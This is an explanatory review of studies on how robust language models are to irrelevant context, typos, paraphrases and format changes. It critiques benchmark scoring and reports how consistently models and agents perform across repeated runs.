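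*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues the opposite, that models become more robust as they get better at a task. This must be true at the limit, because a model that always answers correctly can't be inconsistent. Gemma-4-12B was far from that limit, answering 78.5% of the questions correctly after training. The paper also tested small changes to the prompt's format, such as tabs instead of spaces, which may affect a model differently from thousands of words of text.

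Targeted training can reduce the problem. Lee and colleagues made a training set with the same kinds of added text as NoisyBench and tried several methods on three open models. Better instructions generally made little difference. Training the models to imitate good answers usually lowered their scores, apparently because they lost other abilities. *Reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones, worked better.

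The team's own method, Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), adds a second reward for finding the useful part of the text. The model has to copy or paraphrase that part into a marked section of its reasoning, and another model judges whether it picked the right part. A model rewarded only for its final answer can score well by remembering the answer or guessing. The table shows the harmonic means with hard negatives.

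| Model | Untrained | Trained to imitate | Rewarded for answers | Rewarded for answers and sources (RARE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |

RARE beats an ordinary reward by about two points for each model. The paper reports a much larger gain, 55% over the untrained model, for Qwen3-4B with random documents, but this looks like an arithmetic error. The 11 scores printed beside it have a harmonic mean of 44.6, not 55.5, which is a rise of 25%.

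With hard negatives, the untrained Qwen3-30B scored 28.0 on one of the document datasets in the main results but 61.0 in the training results, so the model or its settings must have differed. The hard negatives for training and testing also came from the same procedure, so the gains from training may be smaller on misleading text from other sources.

Rodionov and colleagues also trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B, on problems preceded by Shakespeare or unrelated conversations. This restored the length of its reasoning more than its accuracy. After training, 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare shortened its reasoning on maths problems by only 2%, down from 29%, but still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, down from 3.1.

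*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a bigger improvement in a newer model: irrelevant documents lowered its score on factual questions by 30% to 40%, but training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%. However, the test seems designed to mislead. Before the real question, the model saw four worked examples, each with documents that supported the answer. The documents for the real question did not contain the answer, so the model had to abandon the pattern from the examples.

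## Fifteen harmless changes to standard benchmarks

Most of the experiments so far tested one or two kinds of change, and each used its own questions, so it is hard to compare, for example, the effects of typos with those of paraphrases. *Brittlebench*, by researchers at Meta and two universities, applies fifteen changes to the same six multiple-choice benchmarks. It also tries to separate the effects of question difficulty and wording on whether a model answers correctly. The paper came out in February 2026, and a revised version followed in October.

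The benchmarks are MMLU, GPQA, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MathQA (maths word problems) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). The models are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word edits | Typos; common words such as "the" removed; spaces around punctuation; runs of extra spaces between words; words merged; words split |
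| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt |
| Added text | A persona; an emotional phrase; an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrases | New words; new sentence structure; free rewording |

GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. The team had a language model check samples of each type of change, and had three experts check the types most likely to spoil a question, such as typos and missing words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the question still contained everything needed to answer it.

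The same changes are not harmless in programming tests. The team also tried two open models on HumanEval, a test of writing computer programs, and word edits cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. Splitting words in the prompt led to code such as "return numbe r", which can't run because of the space inside the name, even though the logic may have been right.

### How much accuracy fell

The table shows five of the eight models. It gives the drop, in percentage points, from the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

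| Model | Clean accuracy | Word edits | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word edits lowered every model's score. Averaged over the six word edits, Claude lost 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.5. Claude's largest drop, 6.5 points, came from runs of extra spaces, which a person would read straight past. Typos lowered its score by 4.3 points, and spaces around punctuation by only 0.2.

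Oddly, every word edit and paraphrase lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, even changing the spaces around punctuation, while padding, which leaves the text of the question intact, lowered it by at most 0.8. Some of these questions may have been in GPT-5's training data, which would have helped it when the text matched exactly, or something else may have differed between the runs.

Both commercial models had to answer with just a letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. For the October version, the team let the open models reason before answering but kept the commercial models' scores from February. This is probably why Qwen3-32B beats both commercial models on clean questions. The table therefore doesn't reliably show whether commercial models are more robust than open ones.

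The paper's main result is a drop of up to about 21%, which matches Llama-3.1-8B's loss when the team put quotation marks around the prompt. The model's score fell to 21.9%, roughly what guessing would give. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the quotation marks lowered the score to 10.7%. That is about half of what random guessing would give, so many of the replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read.

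### Separating difficulty from wording

Suppose a model answers four questions under three conditions, and each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer 0.

| Question | Clean | With a typo | Paraphrased | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.222 |

*Variance* measures how spread out a set of numbers is. For ones and zeros with an average of p, it is p(1 − p). Seven of the twelve answers are right, so the total variance is 7/12 × 5/12 = 0.243. *Brittlebench* splits this total into two parts:

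total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

Variance between questions is high when some questions are always easy for the model and others always hard, while variance within questions is high when the model gets the same question right under one condition and wrong under another. Here the average variance within questions is (0 + 0.222 + 0 + 0.222) / 4 = 0.111. Subtracting this from the total variance of 0.243 leaves 0.132 between questions. The sensitivity share, which the paper calls the brittleness score, is 0.111 / 0.243, or 46%.

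The team found that this share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for Claude and GPT-5. It was over half on MMLU and GPQA and lower on the other four benchmarks.

The sensitivity share depends as much on the benchmark's difficulty as on the model's stability. Suppose two benchmarks each have 100 questions, including two that a model gets right under half of the conditions. On the easy benchmark, the model always gets the other 98 right, and the share is 51%. On the hard one, it always gets 49 right and 49 wrong, and the share is 2%. A share of 46% therefore doesn't mean that 46% of the answers changed or that accuracy fell by 46%.

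The researchers also attribute the high shares on MMLU and GPQA to many models having reached a similar level. That is plausible for MMLU. On GPQA, smaller models may be guessing, which also produces a high share. If a model picked a new option at random under every condition, nearly all of its variance would be within questions.

### One run per question

The share also includes sampling noise. The imaginary model from earlier is unaffected by typos but has an even chance of answering each of 36 of its 100 questions correctly. Its sensitivity share would still be about 54% over many conditions.

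In February, the team treated each model's output as fixed, so that any difference between conditions had to come from the change in the prompt. The October version says one run per question can't separate the effect of wording from random variation, and describes the share as an upper bound. Its full formula has a third term for differences between runs of the same prompt, but the team would have needed repeated runs to estimate it.

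This matters less for Claude, which ran at a temperature of zero, than for GPT-5, which has no temperature setting. The average drops in accuracy are more reliable than the shares, because random gains and losses tend to cancel out over thousands of questions.

### Rankings, combinations and reasoning

People often use benchmarks to decide which model is best. In *Brittlebench*, a single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, though this counts even a swap between two neighbouring models. The paper also reports the *rank correlation*, which is 1 when the order stays the same and would be 0.94 after one such swap. Without worked examples in the prompt, it averaged 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for added line breaks.

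Two problems make these results hard to interpret. The team didn't rank the models on a second clean run, so nobody knows how often closely matched models would swap places by chance. The correlations were also probably calculated from the old scores, because they are the same to four decimal places in both versions of the paper, although the open models' scores changed a great deal.

Combining changes usually lowered accuracy further. On MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and their order mattered. But Qwen3-8B was one of the models most affected by padding alone, so other models might lose much less. In a separate test of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos grew, while adding more spaces or line breaks to the padding had little effect.

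Step-by-step reasoning made Claude only slightly more resistant to typos, missing common words and extra spaces. In the team's test, these changes lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning (from 92.0% to 89.2%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.0% to 90.6%). Reasoning didn't protect GPT-5.4 from typos either in the test by Zhu and colleagues.

The same three changes lowered Claude's score by 2.79 points in the reasoning test but by an average of 5.1 points in the main results. The reasoning test left out questions for which a program could not find an answer in Claude's reply. It also pooled all the questions, so MMLU, by far the largest benchmark, counted for most of the result. If leaving out the unreadable replies explains much of the gap, part of Claude's drop in the main results came from the format of its answers.

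### Fragile models or rigid scoring

The idea that models are very sensitive to the form of a prompt comes largely from two earlier studies. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting, such as the capitals in a label like "Passage:" or the symbol between the label and the text. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks and measured the *spread*, the gap in score between the best and worst formats. The median spread was 7.5 points, and one reached 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B.

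The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so it overstates the difference a user would typically see. If the scores follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen formats would differ on average by a little over a third of the spread among ten, or about 3 points in the median case. But even small differences can change which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, changing the format put the other model ahead by at least 2 points 14% of the time.

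Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, used GPT-3.5 to write about 5,000 rewordings of the instructions and discarded the 10% to 16% that were faulty. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of one model, Flan-T5-large, by an average of 28% and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46%. On one task, a model ranked first out of 11 with one instruction and ninth with another. The team tested each instruction on only 100 examples, so some of these changes in rank are due to chance, but the differences between instructions were statistically significant on 21 of 25 tasks.

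*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argued that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which valid answer the model gave the highest probability, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many of their tasks. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would have given the correct answer in another form.

To test this, Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates that differed in their instructions and in how they labelled the options. They scored most of the results twice, once with a conventional rigid method and once by having another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply matched the right answer.

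With rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points with rigid scoring and 0.5 with the judge. The paper gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, probably a misprint for 1.7, since 17 is impossible with so small a standard deviation.

The next table shows how well the model rankings agreed across templates. The last column comes from human graders, who checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

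| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same verdict in all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

Rigid scoring worked well on MATH because the scoring program could recognise different ways of writing the same expression. The judge reduced the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, from 14.1 points to 1.8, so newer models don't explain the better results.

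The two versions of *Brittlebench* also show how much results can depend on the scoring method. Qwen3-32B averaged 54.8% on the clean questions in the February version and 81.5% in the October version, after the team let it reason and took its answer from the reply.

Hua and colleagues make a strong case that scoring caused many of the largest swings in accuracy. Their last column gives less support to their claim that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct. For 48% of GPQA questions, at least one of the twelve templates changed the verdict, even though the accuracy measured by the judge varied little.

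Their own measure of agreement points the same way. They report *Fleiss' kappa* (κ), which is 1 if all templates always lead to the same verdict and about 0 if they agree no more often than chance. For right-or-wrong verdicts under n conditions, it converts directly into the sensitivity share in *Brittlebench*:

sensitivity share = (1 − κ) × (n − 1) / n

κ ranges from 0.67 to 0.79 across the six benchmarks, which gives shares of 19% to 30%. *Brittlebench* found a little over 25% for its commercial models. One paper presents this level of agreement as evidence of robustness and the other as evidence of brittleness. The comparison is rough because the models and changes differ, but the two papers disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest.

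An answer that software can't read counts as a failure in some uses but not others. A person can see that "the second option" means B, but a company whose software expects a single letter can't use that reply, even if it is correct.

A better judge does not settle the matter for typos or paraphrases either. Hua and colleagues left the questions themselves unchanged, and no scoring method can correct for a change in a question's meaning.

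### Synonyms that change the question

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, compared changes to words with changes to sentence structure. They had Llama-3.3-70B write two versions of each question, one with words replaced by synonyms and one with sentences restructured, for instance from active to passive. They then tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at a temperature of zero.

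| Benchmark | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with new sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.7 points | 1.6 points |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
| AMEGA, clinical cases (score out of 50) | 1.3 points | 0.5 points |

The researchers concluded that models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract understanding of language. But their own example suggests another explanation. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The right answer is "hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory. The synonym version changes this to "ladder of necessities" and the wrong option "expectancy-value" to "anticipation-benefit". The researchers told Llama to keep technical terms, but here it replaced them. A psychology student could still work out the answer, but couldn't rely on recognizing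 the theory's name.

The losses on MMLU also fit the idea that some questions became much harder for everyone. Suppose one question in six became a pure guess among four options. A model that scored 86% on the clean questions would lose about 10 points, one that scored 63% about 6, and one that scored 39% about 2. The actual losses were 9.7 points for gpt-oss-120b, 8.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.7 for Gemma-3-1B. This would explain why larger models lost more on MMLU, which Kostić and colleagues took as a sign that larger models were less robust. Asking people to answer both versions would show how many questions became harder, but the study didn't do this.

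The order of the models on MMLU hardly changed, even though most of their scores fell. When words were replaced with synonyms, only two or three of the 253 pairs of models swapped places. *Brittlebench* would still count that as a changed ranking. The order changed more on SQuAD, where synonyms moved GPT-4.1-nano from 8th place to 12th.

Both studies tested Llama-3.3-70B, and its results show how much depends on the paraphrase. It lost 9.3 points on MMLU when Kostić and colleagues substituted synonyms, but only 0.8 points in *Brittlebench* when GPT-4o reworded the questions with new vocabulary. The second figure is an average over six benchmarks, which may account for some of the gap. Human reviewers also rated about 98% of GPT-4o's paraphrases at least 4 out of 5 for quality.

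However, even a good paraphrase can make a question easier. *Brittlebench* warns that a language model may rewrite a question in more standard language, which other models can answer more easily. Llama-3.1-70B scored about 2 points higher on the paraphrases than on the clean questions. If paraphrasing made some questions easier, gains on those questions could offset losses on others and leave the overall score almost unchanged.

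## Easy questions, repeated and slightly varied

*Brittlebench* asked each question once per condition, so its results can't show whether a wrong answer came from the new wording or from chance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) repeats every question and also asks close variants of it. Google released the benchmark on 24 November 2026 with results for 18 current models. The questions are easy, and the five best models answer 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But when a model has to be right every time on a group of four related questions, the same five succeed on an average of only 85.8% of the groups.

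### Four prompts to a family

The benchmark has 544 prompts, some with images, in 20 categories such as simple arithmetic, everyday physics and following formatting rules. The prompts form 136 *families* of four. According to Faisal's *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026), each family has one original question, the *seed*, and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic.

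One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the forefront have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Changing the picture can change the answer, so these variants are not perturbations. A family of variants tests whether a model can reliably use a skill, such as counting, much as *GSM-Symbolic* did by changing the names and numbers in maths problems. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can cope with misspelt or cluttered questions.

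### Right once or right every time

Researchers have two common ways to score repeated attempts. *pass@k* asks whether a model is right at least once in k attempts, and *pass^k* asks whether it is right in all k. The second comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer service agents. If a model has probability p of answering a prompt correctly, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

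pass^k = p^k

With p = 90% and four attempts, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 65.6%.

*Family pass^4* requires four correct answers to each of the four prompts in a family, or 16 in total. As with macro accuracy on GSM-IC, one wrong answer fails the whole family, but family pass^4 also covers repeats of the identical prompt. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4, at 92.4%, compared with 97.8% on a single try. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest family pass^4 of the top five, at 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, outside the top five, scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

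With only 136 families, the margin of error is roughly 4 points for Astra and 7 each for Carbon and Fable, so Astra's lead over Carbon is probably real, but Carbon's lead over Fable could be due to chance.

Kelly and colleagues also report the Family Reliability Gap, the difference between family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once, and family pass^4. The gap ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points. It adds little to family pass^4, because family pass@4 is close to 100% for strong and weak models alike. This is partly because a model can succeed by luck. A model that guesses between two options will be right at least once in four attempts 94% of the time.

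### Failures in the same few families

If a model's errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, a model with 96% accuracy on a single try would get all 16 attempts right 52% of the time (0.96^16), and one with 98% accuracy would do so 72% of the time. The top five scored 80.5% to 92.4%. To reach Astra's 92.4% with independent errors, a model would need 99.5% accuracy on each try.

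This happens because errors cluster, and pass^4 is higher when the same number of errors is concentrated on fewer prompts. Suppose two models each have a single-try accuracy of 95% on 100 prompts. The first always fails the same five prompts and passes the rest, so its pass^4 is 95%. The second has a 5% chance of failing any prompt on any attempt, so its pass^4 is 81%.

Astra's scores give a rough idea of how concentrated its errors are. Faisal reports that each model answered every prompt six times, for a total of 3,264 answers per model. Astra was 97.8% accurate, so about 72 of its answers were wrong. If these errors were spread at random, they would affect about 56 of the 136 families.

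The number needed for a score of 92.4% is much smaller. The usual way to calculate pass^4 from six answers is to count how many of the 15 sets of four are entirely correct. If one of the six answers is wrong, only five sets are entirely correct, so the family gets a third of the credit. Partial credit would also explain why 92.4% of 136 is not a whole number of families. Astra lost credit equal to 10.3 families. If each affected family lost between two-thirds and all of its credit, 11 to 15 families were affected, each with about five to seven wrong answers out of 24. Astra made no mistakes on at least 121 families.

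Clustered errors are better for users than independent errors would be, because the model is very reliable on most easy questions and its failures are easier to find. If it gets a particular prompt right half the time, asking twice will produce one right and one wrong answer half the time, and the disagreement warns the user. Asking again doesn't help if the model always gives the same wrong answer to a prompt.

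### Mostly errors of sight

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. According to Faisal, mistakes about positions, directions or paths in an image made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. These are shares of the errors, not error rates, so a benchmark with more images would have a larger share of visual errors even if the models were no worse at interpreting each image.

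Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A likely reason is that reasoning can correct a calculation error, but a model that has misread a picture has less reliable information to reason from.

The overall score therefore probably understates how consistent the models are for somebody who types questions without pictures. But the text prompts are not a sample of ordinary questions, because of how the researchers chose them.

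### Questions picked because a model failed

The researchers began with widely shared posts on X and Reddit that showed leading models making elementary mistakes. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts, used it to identify 23 skills, and wrote new seeds for each skill. A seed had to be easy to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge to solve, and surprising if a leading model got it wrong.

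Each question also had to cause at least one error among five models tested in May and June 2026: GPT-5.5, two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1. Each model had four attempts, so one wrong answer in 20 was enough. A question that every model gets right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of passing this filter. The filter is much milder than ANLI's, but it still removes the questions on which models are most consistent, so the scores understate how reliably models answer easy questions in general.

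The filter also makes progress look faster. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the benchmark over the previous six months. Some of that is real, but the questions were chosen because models from May and June got them wrong, and newer models don't necessarily make the same errors. Even the same models would probably do better on a second run, since some of their original errors were due to chance. The contest that Google launched alongside the benchmark has the opposite effect, because it asks the public for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and adding those would lower the scores of unchanged models.

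People found the questions easy but not trivial. At least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly, and Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% accuracy on a single attempt, which the best models exceed. The raters' figure can't be compared with family pass^4, which requires 16 correct answers. A person who was right 90.8% of the time and made errors independently would get all 16 right only 21% of the time, though people's errors surely cluster too.

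Some of the raters' errors may come from carelessness and others from unclear questions. In the mug question, for example, "in the forefront" leaves some room for judgement about which mugs to count. A model that switched between two reasonable readings would lose credit for the whole family of questions, and its score would be the same as if it had miscounted.

Only 112 of the 544 prompts are public. Keeping the other 432 private makes it harder for companies to train on the answers, which is now a risk with AdvGLUE.

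### Agents that repeat the same task

Repeating a test matters even more for an *agent*, a model that carries out a task by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. A run can involve dozens of steps, and a small difference in an early step can change the ones that follow. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues had 15 models attempt each task five times. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests research with web pages and files, and 26 from τ-bench, where the agent handles airline customers' requests.

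Their main measure of repeatability is *outcome consistency*:

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The table shows how one task contributes to this score and to pass@4 and pass^4 calculated from the same five runs.

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.2 |
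| 3 | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency and zero for pass^4. This fits the ordinary meaning of consistency, but a high consistency score alone is not a reason to recommend an agent.

The formula penalizes inconsistency more than it may seem to. If d is the chance that two independent runs of a task end differently, the task's score is 1 − 2d. A score of 0.64 therefore means an 18% chance that a second run will change the outcome. With only five runs, the score also tends to be slightly too high, because an erratic agent can look consistent by chance. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score zero, but would average 0.2.

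Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models, which date from early 2024 to mid-2026 and include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. The researchers also calculated an overall reliability score from consistency, resistance to changes in the task or its tools, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicted its success. Over 24 months, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, although accuracy rose much more. An earlier preprint miscalculated outcome consistency, so figures quoted from that version may be wrong.

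Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The formula for outcome consistency may also contribute, because an agent that succeeds 10% of the time on every task scores 0.64, while one that succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.16. The researchers describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but an agent with an accuracy of either 5% or 95% can't score below 0.81 on outcome consistency.

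The agents also tended to take a similar mix of actions each time they did a task, but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used for the same task varied widely, especially on GAIA. A different order is harmless if the result is the same, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

Where possible, the researchers set the temperature to zero, so most of the remaining variation should come from rounding and server traffic. Reasoning models have no such setting and ran with their defaults, which adds sampling noise. Even so, they were generally more reliable than the other models.

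Rabanser and colleagues also tested agents on five paraphrases of each task, written by GPT-4o. *Prompt robustness* is the accuracy on the paraphrases divided by the accuracy on the original tasks, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Some models lost much more accuracy than others, and the newest were generally a little better. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail 20% of the time or changed the format of the data. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical faults better than a change of phrasing. One possible reason is that an agent can see an error message and try again, but gets no warning when it misreads an instruction.

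Gains can cancel losses in prompt robustness, as they can in the accuracy drop. The sample is also very small, at 26 airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24 of τ-bench's 50. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised accuracy considerably but did not reliably raise consistency. An agent can be perfectly consistent on a faulty task if it does the task properly every time and is marked wrong every time.

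## Limits that all these tests share

Altering a question can change its right answer. If the test still expects the original answer, it can mark a correct model wrong, as the faulty tasks in τ-bench did. Testers who use a program to alter thousands of questions can't read them all to catch these errors.

### Whether the question still means the same

AdvGLUE gives some idea of how often altering a sentence changes its meaning or misleads people. Wang and colleagues, who built it, had people check only the altered sentences that passed the automatic filters. Of every 100 word-level attacks on film reviews, the filters removed about 78, and people rejected 12 of the other 22. In 8 of those 12, fewer than four of the five people agreed on a label, and in the other 4 they agreed on a different label from the original. The paper's summary reports that around 90% of attacks change the meaning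 or mislead people, but the filters had removed most of those before anybody read them.

The table shows the share of checked sentences that people rejected, calculated from the paper's filter rates. The typos come from TextBugger and the synonyms from TextFooler.

| Task | All word-level attacks | Typos | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 53% | 22% | 63% |
| MNLI | 71% | 35% | 78% |
| RTE | 58% | 26% | 57% |
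| QNLI | 70% | 54% | 75% |
| QQP | 68% | 45% | 71% |

Typos were less likely than synonyms to change a question's meaning on every task. If a study finds that synonyms harm a model's performance more than typos do, the difference may therefore come partly from changed questions and not only from the model's sensitivity to wording.

Some faulty items remained in the benchmark anyway. One example printed in the paper starts with two questions, which ask whether somebody can learn MMA (mixed martial arts) at 26 and at 24. The attack changed the first to "You can learn MMA at 24?" Both questions now ask about 24, but the label is still "not equivalent", so the benchmark marks a model wrong for answering that they match.

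That kind of attack also had to pass a text-similarity filter, which uses a neural network to turn each text into numbers and then measures how close the numbers are. Sentences about learning a sport at 24 and at 26 are nearly identical by this measure, even though the age determines the right answer. A high score is good evidence that two texts are about the same thing, but not that they have the same right answer, which can depend on a single digit or a "not".

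A stricter check tests whether each version of a question follows from the other. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, combined this check with a second model that judged whether both versions ask for the same information. People then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the verdict on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

If 2% to 8% of paraphrases are faulty and each question has five, 10% to 34% of questions have at least one faulty paraphrase. GPT-4.1 was right on some wordings and wrong on others for 15% of the GSM8K questions, so faulty paraphrases could explain a good part of that. They are a less likely explanation for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which had mixed results on 48% of the questions. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several judges did not change their conclusions.

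Human judgment isn't a perfect standard either. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), two annotators had low to minimal agreement on paraphrases that used synonyms or switched between active and passive voice. Testers who rely on human checks should report how often the checkers agreed, and rerun the analysis using only the items on which they all agreed.

### Typing errors in real chats

Typo tests usually misspell far more words than most people do. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) put typos in 5%, 10% or 20% of words, and Zhao and colleagues went up to 70% with MulTypo. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) instructed a simulated careless user to make a typo in roughly one word in five.

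According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a review of research on human error, people type characters or words correctly 99.5% to 99.8% of the time. The chance that a five-letter word contains an error is therefore 1% to 2.5% if that rate is per character, but at most 0.5% if it is per word.

Chat logs are messier. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran a grammar checker on users' messages in 1,000 real English chatbot conversations and report an error rate of 9.17. They don't give the unit, but it is probably errors per conversation, because they call the same measure a number of errors in another table. Users wrote about 150 words per conversation, so that would be about 6 errors per 100 words.

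The share of misspelt words must be lower, because the checker also counts grammar mistakes and raises false alarms, which can be very common. *PromptSet* (2024), a collection of prompts that programmers had written into their software, had almost 17,000 apparent misspellings after some cleaning, but only 33% to 40% of a hand-checked sample were real. On that basis, about one prompt in eight contains a typo.

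A rate of 5% is therefore plausible for a hasty user, and 10% is already heavy. Results at 40% or 70% show how a model breaks down, but they are weak evidence about ordinary use.

The mix of typos matters too. *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021) counted how often each kind of error occurred in about 196,000 pairs of misspelt and correct text. The table compares these counts with MulTypo's settings.

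| Typo | Human errors | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter | 38.8% | 28.25% |
| Extra letter | 32.7% | 15.25% |
| Missing letter | 17.7% | 28.25% |
| Swapped letters | 10.8% | 28.25% |

MulTypo swaps letters more than twice as often as these writers did and adds letters less than half as often. But like them, it puts more typos near the end of a word.

Simulated users have the opposite fault of making too few errors. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 play users with the same goals as the real ones. The models' instructions mentioned that people make typos, but the checker found only 2 to 3 errors in their side of each conversation, although they wrote two to three times as many words as real users. They also gave more background and more praise. A chatbot that does well with simulated users may do worse with real ones.

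The best remedy is to use mistakes that people actually made. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) uses spelling mistakes in six languages from Wikipedia's edit history. Nine models lost between 2.3 and 4.3 points, averaged over three tasks and the six languages. Those models are old and small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and people writing encyclopedia articles probably make different mistakes from people typing on phones. But the method would work just as well with chat logs and current models.

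Asking people which errors are realistic is a weaker substitute, because it shows which errors are believable but not how common they are. In a survey for *NLPerturbator* (2024), at least half of the practitioners thought that 18 of 25 kinds of change could occur in real requests for computer code.

### How people would have scored

A drop in accuracy looks worse if people's accuracy wouldn't also drop, but very few of these studies gave people the same clean and perturbed questions. The clearest comparison is still Jia and Liang's from 2017, in which adding a randomly chosen distracting sentence took far fewer points off people's scores than off the computer systems' scores.

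AdvGLUE includes human scores, but they can't show how much the alterations affect people. One annotator averaged 85.5% accuracy across the five tasks on clean questions and about 88% on altered ones. The score on altered questions is high because of how the benchmark selected and scored them. It kept an altered sentence only if at least four of five people agreed on its label, and then scored one of those five against the majority, so the expected score is at least 80% however hard the sentences were to read.

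The evidence on how irrelevant facts in maths problems affect people is mostly indirect. Two of the psychological studies that Shi and colleagues cite concern inattentive children and people who are poor at solving problems, so neither shows how a typical adult would score on GSM-IC.

There is even less evidence on heavy typos. *Correcting the Autocorrect* (2020) remarks, without measuring it, that a sentence becomes very hard for people to understand when 15% of its characters are wrong. In its example, "coffee k cups" becomes "cvfffe uk dups". Still, the remark suggests that a model shouldn't get all the blame for failing on such text.

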